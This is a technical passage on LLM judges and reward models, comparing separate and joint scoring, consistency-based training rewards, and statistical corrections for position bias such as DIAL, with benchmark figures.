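If each answer is represented by two numbers, a model can score answer a against answer b as a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, and an answer compared with itself scores zero. If the second number is always 1, the score becomes a₁ − b₁, the usual difference in rewards. If the second number can vary, preferences can form a cycle. With the answers (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by 0.87. With longer lists of numbers for each answer, the score is a sum of several such terms.

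The model needs only one pass per answer and some quick arithmetic per pair. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently beat an ordinary reward model on RewardBench and predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, where the ordinary model did no better than guessing. But an ordinary reward model is also free of position bias, so these results show the benefit of representing cycles, not whether a score designed to flip when the answers are swapped is more accurate than a verdict from a model that reads both answers together.

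Consistency does not imply accuracy in any of these designs, since a rule that always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The General Preference Model has the same length limit as separate scoring, because each answer must fit with the prompt in one input.

Some judges do better when they score each answer separately, and others do better when they read the two together. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared separate scoring with joint comparison in both orders, each of which takes two passes per pair. On RewardBench, the best result for Llama-3.1-8B was 79.3% with separate scoring and 76.8% with joint comparison. GPT-4o did better with joint comparison, at 90.5% against 88.0%.

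Whether separate scoring is more accurate than joint comparison also depends on the answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini was right 78.1% of the time with separate scoring and 68.0% with joint comparison. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, joint comparison was more accurate, at 67.2% compared with 61.7%. The judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench, so some of that gap may come from ties. Letting GPT-4o-mini comment on each answer separately before comparing them raised its joint comparison accuracy to 78.1% on the deceptive pairs but lowered it to 64.1% on MT-Bench.

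### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Whitehouse and colleagues also changed the training reward. Normally the judge earned a point for each correct verdict. Under the consistency reward, it earned the point only if it was right in both orders of the same pair. The table shows results on PPE Correctness for models with 8 billion parameters. The judge in the last row scores each answer separately. For that judge, the last column counts ties.

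| Training | Right, original order | Right, reversed order | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Separate scoring | – | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Compared with training on both orders, the consistency reward cut flips by 8.1 points. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points. If the other 3.3 points were pairs it now got wrong in both orders, about 59% of the newly consistent verdicts were right, roughly the judge's accuracy in a single order. Single-order accuracy did not improve because the judge became more consistent in its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

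The consistency reward did not remove order effects either. On JudgeBench, the model trained on both orders was right in 63.1% of pairs in the original order and 51.4% in the reverse. With the reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap stayed at about 12 points but changed direction, and the share of flipped verdicts fell only slightly, from 27.7% to 26.0%.

Separate scoring looks far better in the table because the fourth column gives no credit for ties or flips. With half credit for each, the separate scorer would get 58.5% and the judge with the consistency reward would get 58.3%. On JudgeBench, separate scoring still leads under the same rule, 61.7% to 58.4%. At 70 billion parameters, joint comparison is slightly ahead on both benchmarks.

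Majority voting, which averages out chance errors, improved accuracy more than the consistency reward did. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts from the model trained on both orders raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 61.9%, but required 32 times as many runs.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge on labels the judge generates itself, using the judge's consistency to select better labels. The judge's score for verdicts that hold in both orders rose by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. A judge can raise this score just by changing its verdict less often when the answers are swapped, as the 8-billion-parameter judge did, so the increase does not show that accuracy in one order improved.

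If truncation hides the second answer, it limits how often a judge can earn a consistency reward. The reward would push the illustrative judge's threshold toward 0, which would remove the lean toward A. But even at 0, the judge would earn the reward in only 50% of pairs, because the evidence needed to decide the other pairs is never in the same input.

### Estimating the order effect

Statistical correction adjusts a judge's results without changing the judge. DIAL, Cai and colleagues' method, first fits a Bradley-Terry model with a separate order effect for each judge. It keeps the estimated strengths of the chatbots and discards the order effects. It then finds the consensus among the judges' rankings and adjusts it using a smaller set of human comparisons. It also chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weighting would predict a human comparison left out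 of the fit.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. To test their correction, DIAL, they used five order-sensitive judges and showed only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order. A model that pooled all verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while DIAL stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

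Here, removing the order effect improved agreement with people, but the gain came from correcting an unbalanced design. A developer who shows every pair equally often in both orders has less imbalance to correct. Cai and colleagues also treat position bias and disagreement with people as separate problems, which is why DIAL still needs human comparisons after removing the order effect.

Collecting more verdicts in the same unbalanced design only narrows the uncertainty around a biased estimate, as Katoch and colleagues point out. On MT-Bench, their correction for position, length and a judge's preference for related models reversed the order of about 10% of model pairs. There was no independent ranking to show whether the corrected or the original order was more accurate.

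Position is one of the easier biases to correct in this way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons can reveal a preference for a position but not for a fixed feature of an answer, such as elaborate wording. If a judge favors elaborate answers, its verdicts could reflect a bias toward elaboration or the higher quality of those answers, and both explanations predict the same results. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data favored neither explanation, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Separating them requires trusted labels or the same content written both plainly and elaborately.

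Whether comparisons can reveal a penalty for missing text depends on how the answers are scored. With joint comparison and right truncation, the amount of text an answer loses depends on its position and on the other answer, so enough varied comparisons can reveal a penalty. DIAL's single order effect per judge would capture only the average penalty, because the loss varies with the lengths of the prompt and the answers. With separate scoring, each answer always loses the same text, so a penalty for the missing part can't be distinguished from lower quality. To measure it, the researcher would have to score some answers both whole and cut.
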